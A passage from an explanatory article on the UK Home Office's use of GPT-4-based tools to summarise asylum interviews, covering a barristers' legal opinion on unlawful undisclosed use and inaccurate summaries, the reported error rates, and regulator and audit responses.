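In March 2026, shortly before the rollout, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson argued that claimants have a right to this opportunity. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, they conclude that fairness entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how, and to see the summary. They think the failure to tell claimants about the use of AI is likely to be unlawful.

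An interview summary contains the claimant's personal data. They similarly conclude that the Home Office breaches data protection law if the summary is inaccurate and the claimant either gets no explanation of the tool or has no access to the output to correct it.

The rest of the opinion mostly concerns the caseworker. The law requires a decision maker to consider everything material to a claim. A caseworker who relied on a summary that left out the police visit, without reading the full transcript, would risk breaching that requirement. A decision based on an invented fact could also be unlawful, because it would contain a material error of fact. The barristers also argue that the department has a duty to investigate the tool's accuracy and its effect on decisions, including whether it disadvantages particular groups.

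These conclusions are mostly conditional. The opinion gives reasons why a decision could be unlawful, but it does not identify a claimant whom the tool harmed. It was written for a campaign group and is not a court ruling. The barristers said they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris's department stated such a requirement the following month, which partly answers this criticism, but the barristers also wanted technical measures and audits to ensure that caseworkers comply.

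They doubted the 9% figure because the Home Office had not explained what kinds of inaccuracy it had counted. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many of the faulty summaries contained invented information and how many had left something out. The same problem applies to the 22% figure.

The barristers urged the Chief Inspector to examine the tools. In October 2026, WIRED reported that the inspectorate was considering doing so and had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the following year. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate would not confirm any topic before publishing its priorities. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit, and reports that no audit is planned.

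The Information Commission, the data regulator, is already investigating the Home Office's refusal to disclose how staff use the tools and what training they received. The department has not listed either tool in the government's public register of algorithms, and told Illingworth's sources that it is completing its records retrospectively.

The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. Those evaluations would be more useful if they reported omissions separately and measured how much of the transcript caseworkers read. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If that includes the version that writes the summaries, the 22% figure will soon no longer apply to the tool caseworkers use, and the Home Office will need to test the replacement.
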